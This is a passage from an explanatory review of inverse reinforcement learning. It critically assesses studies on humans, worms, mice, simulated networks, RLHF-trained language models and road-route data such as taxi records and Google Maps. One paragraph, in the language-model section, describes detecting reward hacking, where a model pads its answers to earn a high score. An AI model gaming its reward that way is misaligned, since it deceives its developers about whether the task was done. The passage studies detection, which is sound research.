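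The main alternative to inverse reinforcement learning is plain imitation. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) designed a task to separate the two in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*. They scanned the brains of 43 people who watched others play three slot machines. Each machine paid out the same three foods with different probabilities, and the watchers never saw which food came out. They did know the food preferences of the two players they watched, one of whom shared their tastes while the other had dissimilar ones.

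On a third of the trials, the watchers chose a machine themselves. At the end of the experiment, they received a food drawn from one of the machines they had chosen and were expected to eat it, so they had a reason to work out which machine was best for them.

In this version of the problem, the observer already knows the player's preferences and infers each machine's payoffs. In the studies described so far, the observer knew how the game worked and inferred the preferences. A choice depends on preferences and payoffs together, so an observer who knows one can learn something about the other.

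Copying another player works well when the two have the same tastes, and fails badly when their tastes are opposite. To make the comparison fairer, Collette and colleagues let their imitation model reverse what it had learned when the other player's tastes were different, so that it avoided whatever that player liked and chose whatever that player avoided.

The two strategies can lead to different choices. Suppose an observer values chocolate at 10, crisps at 8 and raisins at 0, while the player values them at 0, 8 and 10. One machine nearly always gives crisps, and the player uses it often. An observer who simply reverses the player's choices will avoid that machine, but one who works out that it gives crisps will know that it is worth nearly 8 to her as well.

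The watchers chose their best machine about equally often whichever player they had seen. After watching the player with different tastes, they chose the middle machine less often and the worst one more often. Simple reversal predicts instead that choices of the best and worst machines change by similar amounts and choices of the middle one stay the same. When the researchers fitted both models to each person's choices, the inference model did better for almost everyone. The models differed most on the middle machine, because people varied widely in how often they chose it and the inference model predicted this variation much better.

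The researchers also simulated people who followed each strategy and checked that their statistical comparison identified the correct one. This check matters because a flexible model can come out ahead just by fitting almost any data. The inference model also did better than several other models, including one in which watchers learned which machines the player preferred without thinking about the foods.

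The brain scans provided further evidence. While participants watched either player choose, activity in part of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain associated with thinking about other people's minds, rose with the chosen machine's value to that player. If the activity had reflected the watchers' own tastes, it would have fallen as the machine became more valuable to the player with opposite tastes. The researchers found no region that followed this pattern.

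The experiment is good evidence that people can distinguish another person's preferences from the payoffs available, at least in a simple task after the researchers have taught them those preferences. It does not show that the brain runs an IRL algorithm, since another method that produced similar estimates would predict similar choices and brain activity. It also does not show how people learn preferences and payoffs when they know neither.

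## Animals and trained AI systems, where the reward can be checked

Game scores and questionnaires give only partial evidence of what a participant wanted. With animals and AI systems, researchers can influence or set the reward themselves, then check whether IRL recovers it. For example, they can withhold water from a mouse, which should make it value water more, or write the reward function used to train a program. If a method fails under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it on people.

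### Fed and starved worms

The roundworm *C. elegans* remembers the temperature it last lived at. It later seeks out that temperature if it had plenty of food there and avoids it if it starved. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) used this behaviour to test IRL in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. They kept worms at 20°C with or without food, then put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate with no food and a steady temperature gradient. The gradients ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C and 20 to 26°C, and the researchers tracked the worms for an hour.

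A worm doesn't know where it is on the plate, so the researchers described its state by the temperature and how fast the temperature was changing. They also allowed for inertia, because a worm tends to keep crawling the way it is already going. In their model, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is proportional to

$$p(s'|s)\,e^{v(s')},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the worm would drift there anyway and $v$ is the value of being there. Without $p$, the method could mistake crawling in a straight line for a preference.

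For fed worms, the inferred values peaked at a steady 20°C. Below 20°C the worms valued rising temperatures, and above it they valued falling ones. For starved worms, 20°C had a lower value than the temperatures around it. They avoided 20°C using only the temperature, not its rate of change.

The main contribution of IRL here is the finding about the rate of temperature change, since fed worms can be seen gathering near 20°C without it. A model that included the rate of change predicted left-out recordings better than one based on temperature alone. The pattern also disappeared in worms without AFD neurons, which sense changes in temperature. This is useful evidence from outside the model, but removing AWC neurons, which also sense such changes, made no difference, and the worms without AFD neurons headed for the cold, so they had lost more than one part of their strategy.

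The study leaves open whether food changed what the worms wanted or what they believed. A fed worm may value 20°C only because it expects to find food there. If so, the value should fade once the worm learns that the plate is empty. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the model by dividing the recordings into nine parts and predicting each from the other eight. They did not run a transfer test, which they could have done by fitting the model to two of the gradients and predicting the third.

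### Thirsty mice and rewards that switch

A thirsty animal wants water less once it has drunk, but standard IRL assumes a fixed reward function. Newer methods infer several reward functions, often called intentions, and estimate when the animal switches between them.

Several studies have applied inverse reinforcement learning to the same recordings of mice in a dark maze with 127 nodes. Two groups of ten mice moved freely for seven hours, and one group was short of water. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fitted two intentions to each group, using about 200 recorded paths per group.

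In the thirsty group, one intention led to the water port by the shortest route, and the other led back to the entrance, where the mice stayed. In the other group, neither intention led to the water. One resembled exploring, and the other again favoured the entrance.

IRL therefore inferred an interest in water in the group that should have had one. The names of the intentions are less certain. The researchers call the return to the entrance "tired", but a mouse might also go there because it feels safer. The switch itself also has another possible explanation. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that left after drinking may have been as thirsty as before but have learned that the port would be empty for a while. Unless the model tracks the time since the last drink, a change in what is available can look like a change in what the mouse wants.

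The newest of these methods lets the animal's recent history influence the switching, and learns from the data how much history matters. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) applied it to the ten thirsty mice. The new method scored −0.65 on left-out data, against −0.73 for SWIRL, an earlier method that also uses history. If these scores are average log probabilities per move, the new method typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL. Better prediction does not show that the new reward maps are closer to what the mice wanted. One inferred intention, "explore", had no main destination and less decisive choices, so it could describe a real motive or just the moves that the model could not explain.

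Other researchers have compared the reward maps themselves. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports correlations between maps from several methods, including Dynamic-IRL, which infers a mixture of rewards whose weights change over time. It treats maps from an earlier study as the "ground truth". Researchers can't observe a mouse's reward function directly, so a match with those maps shows only that two analyses agree.

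Brain recordings offer a more independent check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies mice that explored an arena with no explicit reward. The researchers turned video of the mice into 159 sequences of short behaviours, such as grooming and sniffing, and inferred a reward from them. The average inferred reward correlated at about 0.3 with the average level of dopamine fluctuations in part of the brain, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. A perfect match was unlikely because dopamine is thought to reflect the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, not the reward alone.

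### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers who know the true reward still need a fair way to compare it with the inferred one. In the example of the driver who moves between A and B, the true and shaped reward functions produce identical behaviour, but the correlation between their four rewards is only 0.05.

The EPIC and STARC distances avoid this by removing differences that do not affect behaviour. One version of STARC has three steps:

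1. Replace each reward with $r(s,a)+\beta E[V(s')]-V(s)$, where $V$ is the value of each state to someone who picks actions at random. Potential shaping lowers $V(s)$ by $h(s)$, so it cancels out.
2. Divide all the results by the square root of the sum of their squares, which removes differences of scale.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. The answer runs from 0 to 1.

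The table applies this to the driver, with rewards listed in the order stay at A, drive to B, stay at B, return to A.

| Reward function | Rewards | After step 1 | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0, −0.5, 1, 0 | −0.09, 0.09, 0.84, −0.84 | 0 |
| Shaped | 0, 1.3, 0.8, −2 | −0.09, 0.09, 0.84, −0.84 | 0 |
| True, doubled | 0, −1, 2, 0 | −0.18, 0.18, 1.68, −1.68 | 0 |
| Dislikes driving, indifferent to B | 0, −0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25 | 0.43 |
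| Opposite of true | 0, 0.5, −1, 0 | 0.09, −0.09, −0.84, 0.84 | 1 |

EPIC removes shaping without using the environment's transition probabilities. STARC uses them, so a STARC distance of 0 applies only to the environment it was computed for. The shaped reward here has a STARC distance of 0 but still gives the wrong forecast when the road closes.

### A simulated neural network

In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) tested recovery and transfer together. They simulated a network of eight connected neurons, each of which could fire or stay silent. The network received a reward of 1 when exactly two neurons fired in response to one input, or exactly six in response to the other, and 0 otherwise. It was also penalised when the neurons' firing depended closely on the inputs and on one another.

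The researchers then applied IRL to the network's activity without assuming a particular form for the reward. The inferred rewards fell into two clusters, and the patterns in the higher cluster were exactly the ones that had been rewarded. With enough data, the inferred reward also predicted how the network would adapt when one input became rarer or a neuron was removed.

The number of possible patterns doubles with every added neuron, so larger networks require assumptions about the reward. In a ring of twelve neurons, the true reward was 1 when exactly four adjacent neurons fired. Chalk and colleagues tried three forms of reward function: one in which only a few patterns are rewarded, one based on pairs of neurons, and one based only on how many neurons fire. All three matched the true reward reasonably well when averaged over the patterns the network produced. But the function based on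 the number of neurons firing failed to predict what happened when the penalty for complex firing rose, probably because the trained network usually fired adjacent neurons together, so the number alone predicted the reward well until the penalty changed.

Chalk and colleagues built the network to follow the same behavioural model that the inference assumed. They acknowledge that the method could give misleading results if a real brain is only roughly optimal or adapts only partly to new conditions.

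### Reconstructing what trained a language model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, which is a program trained on human judgements, scores each answer. The language model learns to score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training works perfectly, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ becomes proportional to

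$$\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $R$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the worm model, with the original model in place of inertia. But researchers had to guess how a worm would drift, whereas they can sample the original language model as often as they like.

Suppose the original model gives a polite and a rude answer equally often, and the trained model is polite 90% of the time. The odds of a polite answer have risen from 1 to 9, so its reward is higher by $\lambda \ln 9$, or about $2.2\lambda$. If the original model had already been polite 90% of the time, the same behaviour would imply no difference in reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the trained model's behaviour, so only comparisons between answers to the same prompt are meaningful.

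Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover such a reward from two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The true reward came from a classifier that scores text for toxicity. They searched for a reward function that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin. They drew the training examples from 1,500 sentences already labelled toxic or non-toxic, and described the aim as learning from perfect demonstrations.

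The inferred rewards matched the labels with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, where guessing would give 50%. A separate error analysis of 500 test sentences implies lower accuracies of 74.6% and 84.6%. It also compares the inferred reward with the true one, and the table shows this comparison for the larger model. The true reward's accuracy can be calculated from the other figures.

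| Reward function | Matches the labels | Matches the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every sentence non-toxic | 50% | 64.2% |
| Inferred from the larger model | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| True reward | about 83% | 100% |

Predicting the labels does not show that IRL recovered the reward. The inferred reward matched the labels about as well as the true reward did, but the two rewards agreed on only 72% of sentences. Two unrelated toxicity detectors with the same error rates would agree on about 70%, so this is little evidence of anything beyond a shared ability to spot toxic text. Any method that learns from labelled toxic and non-toxic sentences should acquire that ability, whatever reward trained the language model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to IRL, because it counts any score below zero as toxic and the position of zero is arbitrary. Comparing how the two rewards rank answers would avoid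 this problem.

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new language models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the chance of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, close to the 6.7% with the true reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% with the true reward. The match for the larger model is weak evidence, because the original training had barely changed the model's behaviour.

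### Later attempts with language models

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied Bayesian IRL to pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from the trained model, adding the data in five rounds. When they trained a new model on the reward estimate from the first round, it avoided toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic or stopping abruptly. Training on estimates from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, without these failures.

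Bou and colleagues found that inferring the reward in five rounds instead of one produced a much narrower range of possible rewards, with similar raw accuracy. Accuracy on pairs of answers is therefore a poor measure of how tightly the data constrain the reward. Even a narrow range may be wrong, because the behavioural model may be misspecified. The method was less accurate when the true reward measured helpfulness, a vaguer goal. It then picked the trained model's answer about 73% of the time, even with an 8-billion-parameter model.

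Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, gave extra weight to pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. They report that this brought the inferred reward closer to the true one on STARC and other measures. They also prove that the extra constraints leave fewer possible rewards. However, language models sample their answers at random, so the trained model's answer is sometimes the worse of the two, and requiring it to score higher could rule out the true reward.

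The most direct comparison of inferred and true rewards is in *IR³*, by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each of five known reward models, then trained a separate network to pick the trained model's answer from a set that also contained four answers from the original model. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, lower than the "at least 0.89" claimed in the paper's introduction. The two rewards ranked a pair of answers the same way in 84% to 88% of cases. This is much stronger evidence that the method recovers the reward than accuracy on human labels, because the inferred reward is compared with the one used to train the model.

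Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the inferred rewards, and these models recovered about 94% of the improvement in true reward on average. Their answers still differed noticeably from those of the model they were meant to reproduce, with a statistical divergence about half that of the untrained model. A method that learned directly from the pairs of answers, without a separate reward function, did slightly better on both measures. Successful retraining therefore doesn't show that a separate reward function was needed.

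An explicit reward function can still help find reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Beigi and colleagues split the inferred reward into parts and looked for those that were unusually high on known examples of hacking, such as padded answers. The resulting score ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples, so it may miss kinds of hacking that nobody has recognised.

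### From known rewards to people

Language models are unusually favourable subjects for IRL. RLHF is designed to produce behaviour close to softmax choice, and researchers can give a model the same prompt thousands of times and compare its behaviour before and after RLHF. They have no record of the commuter from before she had preferences, so they can't use a similar comparison to separate habit from desire in her 80/20 split. She also may not be maximising any single reward function. Success with a language model is therefore weak evidence that IRL would work on her.

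The animal experiments suggest a check that could be used with people. In the onion-sharing game, researchers could pay a random half of the players a small bonus for every onion their partner receives. IRL should then infer that this half places a higher value on helping. If players also earned money for their own soup, researchers could predict the size of the difference from the ratio of the two payments. If a method failed to detect the bonus, its estimates of unpaid generosity would be hard to trust. Detecting it would show that the method had recovered a motive the researchers added, but would not verify its estimates of the generosity players already had.

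## Records of travel, driving and walking

Researchers don't set the reward for drivers on public roads, but they know almost everything else that IRL requires. A map shows which turns are possible, so researchers don't have to estimate the transition probabilities. Phones and satellite receivers record drivers' choices, and researchers can determine the time, distance and road type of each alternative. Once a trip ends, they also know where the driver was going.

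IRL also has an advantage over imitation learning when trips have different destinations. A turn that leads towards the airport may lead away from the station, so imitation learning needs separate turn probabilities for each destination, while IRL can use one reward function for all of them. On a map of 300,000 road segments, any of which could be a destination, a full table of turn probabilities would be 300,000 times as large as a table of rewards.

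Drivers don't always take the fastest route, so their preferences have to be inferred. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, cite earlier research in which 102 drivers took the route that a commercial planner rated fastest on only 35% of 2,517 trips. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes for a familiar journey in six situations, including rush hour, midnight and just after snow. No more than eight students chose the same route in any situation, and 15 chose different routes in different situations.

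### Pittsburgh's taxi drivers

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* uses the same 25 drivers' records as the taxi study that introduced maximum-entropy IRL. In that study, Ziebart and colleagues split the recordings into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stood still for long enough, and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too noisy or too circular. Drop-offs are difficult to identify because a stop to let out a passenger can look like a wait at a long red light. If the researchers miss a drop-off, two trips become one, and the driver seems to have chosen a strange detour.

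The study's main result, 78.8%, is the average share of distance that the predicted and real routes had in common over 7,403 trips, not the proportion of trips the model predicted correctly. Two sensible routes between the same places are likely to share some streets, especially near the start and end, which helps explain why always predicting the fastest route scores 72.4%.

The study also expresses its learned weights in seconds of interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. Each additional road segment, for example, counts as 1.4 extra seconds, whatever its length. The researchers fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so the weights describe how the group trades off different kinds of roads and turns. They can't show whether individual drivers differ as much as the students did.

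The rival models in that study all used some kind of reward function. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* adds methods that do not infer one. The simplest looks up what drivers previously did at the same junction, given either their last few road segments or the area they were heading for. Another, Predestination, predicts a driver's destination by assuming that people travel efficiently towards it. The table shows the best version of each method.

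| Task | Looking up past turns | Assuming fast or efficient travel | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn, correct | 86.2% | – | 93.2% |
| Route, average distance shared | 62.5% | 72.5% | 82.6% |
| Route, at least 90% of distance shared | 30.1% | 44.0% | 61.0% |
| Destination, error after 10% of the trip | 9.3 km | 7.7 km | 6.7 km |
| Destination, error after 60% of the trip | 7.6 km | 4.5 km | 4.7 km |
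| Destination, error after 90% of the trip | 6.4 km | 3.7 km | 3.1 km |

IRL predicted turns and routes better than every method that did not infer a reward. It predicted destinations about as well as Predestination in the middle of a trip and somewhat better at the beginning and end.

The advantage is larger for routes than for turns partly because errors accumulate. If a trip had ten junctions and errors at each were independent, a method that is right 86.2% of the time would get the whole trip right 23% of the time, and one that is right 93.2% of the time would do so 49% of the time. Looking up past turns also works less well when there are few examples. Its accuracy at junctions fell from 85.8% to 59.3% when Ziebart and colleagues specified the destination more precisely, because few recorded drivers had passed a given junction on the way to exactly that place.

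This is a real advantage of IRL, but the comparison gave the two methods different information. The lookup treats all junctions as unrelated, whereas IRL used the type, speed and number of lanes of each road, along with the time of day and live traffic reports. Without the time and traffic information, IRL still predicted 91.0% of turns. It would be fairer to compare IRL with a classifier that predicts the next turn from the same road features and the direction of the destination, but neither taxi paper tests one.

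### Counting routes that overlap

In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues chose maximum-entropy IRL over the behavioural model used in Bayesian IRL partly because of how each divides trips among routes. They give an example with three equally good routes from A to B. Two roads leave A, and one of them later splits in two. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a third of the trips. The Bayesian IRL model divides trips equally at each junction, so the road that doesn't split gets half and the other two routes get a quarter each. They consider this a flaw because equally good routes should be equally likely.

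Researchers in transport economics worry about the opposite error. Suppose one of the two roads splits only to pass on either side of a small park. Most drivers would probably think of the two sides as one route, so it would be more accurate to predict half the trips on the other road and a quarter on each side of the park. Maximum-entropy IRL would predict a third on each, moving a sixth of all trips away from the other road just because the map includes both sides of the park. When real drivers don't match this prediction, the fitting procedure adjusts the weights to compensate, which changes the inferred preferences.

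*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews how transport researchers have modelled route choice. Since 2013, economists have used recursive logit, a model that under standard assumptions is the same as maximum-entropy IRL on a road map. Later versions treat overlapping routes as closer substitutes for each other than for separate routes. The review recommends duplicating a road in the model and checking whether the predicted traffic changes when it shouldn't.

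### Google Maps

The largest study of this kind, Barnes and colleagues' *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), fitted a reward function to a worldwide network of about 200 million road segments. It used 110 million Google Maps trips for training and 10 million for evaluation, all from a two-week period and made with the app's navigation switched on. The researchers removed trips that had loops or poor GPS signals or were unusually long. The average drive was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments.

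The researchers split the network into regions and trained a separate reward function for each. Training ran on a large cluster of graphics processors and used the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on one processor. After training, the system can calculate and store every road's reward in advance, and an ordinary shortest-path search then finds the best route for each request. A copied policy would have to choose every turn afresh for each request, which the researchers considered too slow for many online services.

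The reward function had two parts. One was a neural network that used features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. The other gave a separate reward to every permitted move from one road segment to the next and accounted for nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters.

The researchers measured the improvement offline, by comparing the model's best route with the route people took on dates excluded from training. They report no experiment that gave some live users the new routes and others the old ones. Their main baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The table shows how often each method matched the whole route exactly. They tested the full range of models in only nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando.

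| Method | Driving, worldwide | Driving, nine areas | Two-wheelers, nine areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| IRL, weighted sum of features | – | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| IRL, neural network | – | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| IRL, separate reward for each road | – | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| IRL, neural network and separate rewards | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

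The reported improvement of 16 to 24% is relative. Worldwide, exact matches for driving rose by 6.8 percentage points from 42.8%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% is for two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters in the nine areas, where exact matches rose by 10.9 points. The paper's abstract describes the whole range as an improvement "at a global scale", and Rawat and Rust repeat this, but the researchers had no worldwide data for two-wheelers.

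Exact matching counts a route as a failure even if only one segment in a hundred is wrong. A more lenient measure divides the number of segments that the two routes share by the number that appear in either. On this measure, the worldwide score for driving rose from 69.1% to 72.1%, so many of the new exact matches may have replaced routes that were already nearly right.

The study doesn't compare IRL with a method that learns from the recorded trips without a reward function, so it can't show whether IRL predicts better than imitation learning. The fastest-route baselines assume a reward and don't learn from the trips. Any method that learned from 110 million trips would presumably achieve some of the same improvement.

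### Planning ten steps ahead

Maximum-entropy IRL considers every route to the destination, including routes that wander or go round in circles, and this can make the calculation break down. Suppose that every junction offers two ways on and every road carries a penalty of $c$. There are about $2^n$ routes made of $n$ roads, each with weight $e^{-cn}$, so together they have a weight of

$$2^n e^{-cn} = (2e^{-c})^n.$$

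If $c$ is more than $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, this total shrinks as routes get longer. If $c$ is smaller, the total grows without limit, and under the model drivers almost never arrive. Barnes and colleagues prove the general version of this condition. They ran into the problem during training when penalties became too small, and controlled it by carefully choosing the starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

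They also developed a method that balances accuracy against computation by limiting how far ahead the model considers every alternative. Any finite limit prevents the breakdown described above. For the first $H$ steps, the model uses softmax choice over all possible onward routes. After that, it assumes that the driver takes the best remaining route, which takes much less computation. With $H=1$ this is the behavioural model of Bayesian IRL, and with no limit it is maximum-entropy IRL. A limit of ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum-entropy IRL. Each step is one road segment, and ten segments cover about a kilometre on an average drive.

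The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby alternatives and relying on approximations beyond that. The evidence for this is weak. In the nine areas, the ten-step model matched 50.3% of drives exactly and maximum-entropy IRL matched 50.1%. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. For two-wheelers, the lead over the next-best model was also about 0.2 points, and the corresponding probability is 12%. The researchers call both gains statistically significant, although the usual threshold is 5%, and note that their test is conservative because the models made predictions for the same trips.

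The limited horizon is easier to justify as a way of saving computation. In their simulated crossing and overtaking tasks, Kim and colleagues have since let the planning depth vary with the situation.

### What the road rewards contain

In both nine-area columns of the results table, at least half of the gain over the hand-tuned baseline appears only when each road has its own reward. General preferences, such as a dislike of narrow roads, account for the rest.

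The reward learned for an individual road can reflect things other than preference, such as errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which cancelled the mistake. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open when posts blocked it, and the model learned a large penalty there. These corrections improve the directions that people receive, but they don't show what drivers prefer. Each correction also applies only to its own road, so it would not help to predict the use of a new one.

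Traffic can have a similar effect, because the researchers predicted travel times from past traffic rather than live conditions. If drivers often avoid a road because an app or the radio warns them of a jam, the road's predicted travel time is still short, and the model can fit their choices only by lowering the road's reward.

The selection of trips also matters, because everyone in the data was using the app to navigate. Suppose the app suggests one of two routes, 60% of drivers follow it without thinking, and the others have no preference and split evenly. Then 80% of trips use the suggested route. A softmax choice model fitted to these trips would give that route a reward $\ln 4$ higher than the other's, although no driver prefers it. If the app's suggestions at the time were similar to the hand-tuned baseline's routes, drivers following them would also have raised the baseline's score,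 and the improvement from IRL might be understated.

Barnes and colleagues found that a reward function trained in one region predicted routes less well in others. They attribute this to local preferences, but regional differences in map errors, traffic and road rules could produce the same result. They acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want, even after careful filtering of the data.

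In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described this as the largest published real-world application of IRL they knew of. Tran and colleagues accept that it shows IRL can work on networks of this size, but they call the evidence "emerging". Outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation because the trip data are private. Routes chosen with a platform's help also may not reflect the general population's preferences.

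### Beliefs, constraints and selection

Tran and colleagues give the same warning about travel data in general. They divide the process that produces a travel record into four layers: what the network allows, what the traveller wants, how she turns those wants into choices, and how a device or survey records the choices. An error in any layer other than what the traveller wants can end up in the inferred reward.

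One example is a driver who appears to avoid a toll road. She may dislike paying, but she may also have to drop a child at school on the way, have no vehicle that could use the road, or not know that it is quicker. Congestion caused by other drivers may have put her off, or she may have used the road while her GPS signal was missing. A flexible enough reward function can fit all six cases by giving the toll road a low reward.

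If a road is closed, the model should remove it from the available actions. Giving it a large penalty instead leaves some chance of driving down it, and when the road reopens, researchers don't know how much of the penalty to remove. When the GPS record has gaps, researchers usually pick the most likely path and treat it as fact, but some newer methods add up the probabilities of all the paths that could fill the gap.

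Congestion creates a further difficulty, because each traveller's choice affects the others. Suppose that 1,000 people like the commuter choose between her two routes. The slow route always takes 25 minutes. The fast one takes $n/40$ minutes when $n$ people use it, so with 800 people it takes 20. The city then improves the fast route, cutting five minutes from the journey at any level of traffic. A forecast that uses her inferred penalty of 0.277 per minute and assumes a 15-minute journey puts 941 people on the fast route. But with that many people the journey would take 18.5 minutes, and some would go back to the slow route. Traffic on the fast route settles at about 893 people and 17.3 minutes, a saving of 2.7 minutes instead of five. The first forecast is wrong, even though the inferred reward is exactly right here, because it ignores the delay that the extra travellers cause.

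### Reading off a value of time

Planners often want to know how much people would pay to save travel time, for instance to decide whether a new road is worth building. If the reward is $-\theta_t$ for each minute and $-\theta_m$ for each dollar, a minute is worth $\theta_t/\theta_m$ dollars. The noise level in the choices cancels in this ratio, as it does in any ratio of weights.

The commuter's penalty of 0.277 per minute can be converted to dollars only if she also makes choices that involve money. Suppose the fast route has a $1 toll on randomly chosen days, and she takes it on 60% of those days instead of the usual 80%. Her odds of taking it fall from 4 to 1.5, so the penalty for paying a dollar is $\ln 4 - \ln 1.5$, or about 0.98 units. Her time is then worth $0.277/0.98$, or about 28 cents a minute, which is $17 an hour.

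This works only because the toll varied at random. One requirement that Tran and colleagues list is that prices and travel times must not be linked to anything the researcher has left out. Real tolls often break this rule, because operators raise them when traffic is heavy. Suppose the $1 toll applies only on busy days, when the slow route takes ten minutes longer than the fast one instead of five. With the same preferences, the commuter now pays the toll on 86% of those days. A researcher who uses average travel times still records a five-minute difference. He sees her take the fast route more often when it costs money, and wrongly infers that each dollar she pays raises her utility by 0.41 units.

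The researcher also has to list the routes that were actually available and correctly model how rewards depend on time and money. If people mind the tenth minute of delay more than the first, a model that gives every minute the same value will be misleading.

Neither of the large driving studies meets these requirements. The taxi study's features include no prices, so its estimates in seconds can show how much extra driving time a driver would accept to avoid a turn, but not how much money. The features that Barnes and colleagues list don't include prices either. Even with prices, their separate road rewards would be a problem. If a road's predicted travel time is the same on every trip, the model can represent a dislike of that time through the weight on minutes or the road's own reward, and the recorded routes can't show how much belongs to each.

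Tran and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the reward has a simple part and a flexible part:

$$r(s,a) = \theta \cdot x(s,a) + g(z(s,a)).$$

The simple part contains time, money and other features that matter for policy, and a neural network $g$ models everything else. The same problem returns if $g$ can also depend on time. A penalty of 0.277 per minute with no contribution from $g$ predicts exactly the same choices as a penalty of 0.1 per minute with another 0.177 per minute included in $g$. Researchers therefore have to restrict the network so that it cannot include the effects they want to measure.

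### From single trips to whole days

Transport researchers also use IRL to study how people arrange a day. In another of the review's examples, a parent leaves home, drops a child at school before a deadline, goes to work, buys groceries and returns. The state has to include her location, the time, what she has done and what she still has to do. Her actions include travelling and starting or ending an activity. The length of each activity matters because an extra hour at work leaves less time for everything after it. A model that predicts the next activity well can still get the length of the day wrong.

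Constraints are harder to see here than on a road map. Suppose a parent has to stay with her children on four evenings out of five and goes out on half of her free evenings. She is at home on 90% of evenings, so a model that omits her childcare duties would estimate that she values staying in $\ln 9$, or 2.2 units, more than going out, although she is indifferent between the two when she is free. A planner relying on the model would underestimate how much she would use a late bus if she had childcare.

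Researchers can seldom settle such questions from the data. Phone networks record only roughly where people are, and give little information about what they are doing there. Surveys cover the purpose of each trip and other members of the household, but usually for only a day or two. Tran and colleagues describe two recent IRL studies, one from 2024 that inferred rewards from phone signals and tested them in new settings, and one from 2025 that generated daily schedules from a large travel survey. A third, from 2026, used surveys from Singapore and turned the learned policy into readable decision rules. The rules describe what the model does, which is useful for checking it, but they may not describe what the travellers want.

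Methods that infer no reward can also produce realistic schedules. A 2019 system generated daily schedules for a whole region's population, and according to the review, its developers checked them against population targets. The review does not rank the methods, so it does not show whether IRL predicts people's daily schedules better than the best method that infers no reward.

Tran and colleagues find the strongest evidence for handling large networks, learning rewards that depend on context, filling in incomplete journeys and generating schedules. There is much less evidence about real changes, such as new tolls or closures, and much less that a reward learned on one network works on another. A 2023 study of taxis in Shanghai predicted trips to destinations left out of its training data, which is harder than predicting more trips to familiar places, but the roads and the city stayed the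 same. Most work in the field is on road traffic. The review covers walking and cycling, but none of the twelve studies in its evidence summary is specifically about either.

The review recommends copying observed behaviour to predict the next turn on a familiar network, and using IRL for new destinations. For estimating a value of time on a network of moderate size, it suggests that the economists' recursive logit, which has a few weights that people can inspect, may be better than a neural network.

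## Records of purchases, trading and online activity

Company records often include prices, which the taxi and Google Maps studies lacked. Researchers can therefore estimate how much customers will pay and predict how they would respond to prices that nobody has charged yet. But the company usually decides what each customer sees, and people may buy or watch things they later regret.

### Replacing bus engines

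Economists' method of inferring preferences from sequential choices grew out of a 1987 study of bus maintenance. John Rust analysed the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who looked after the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it. In Rust's model, the state is the mileage since the last replacement. An engine costs more to run as its mileage rises, while replacing it costs a large sum at once and resets the mileage to zero. Rust looked for the replacement cost and running costs that best explained when Zurcher replaced engines.

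A simplified version shows why it matters that the manager looks ahead. Suppose an engine is either new or worn. A new one has a 2% chance of becoming worn each month, and a worn one stays worn until the manager replaces it. He replaces 0.1% of new engines and 5% of worn ones each month. Replacement has the same cost and result in both cases, so under softmax choice the value of a new engine exceeds that of a worn one by the logarithm of the ratio of the two replacement rates, $\ln 50$, or about 3.91.

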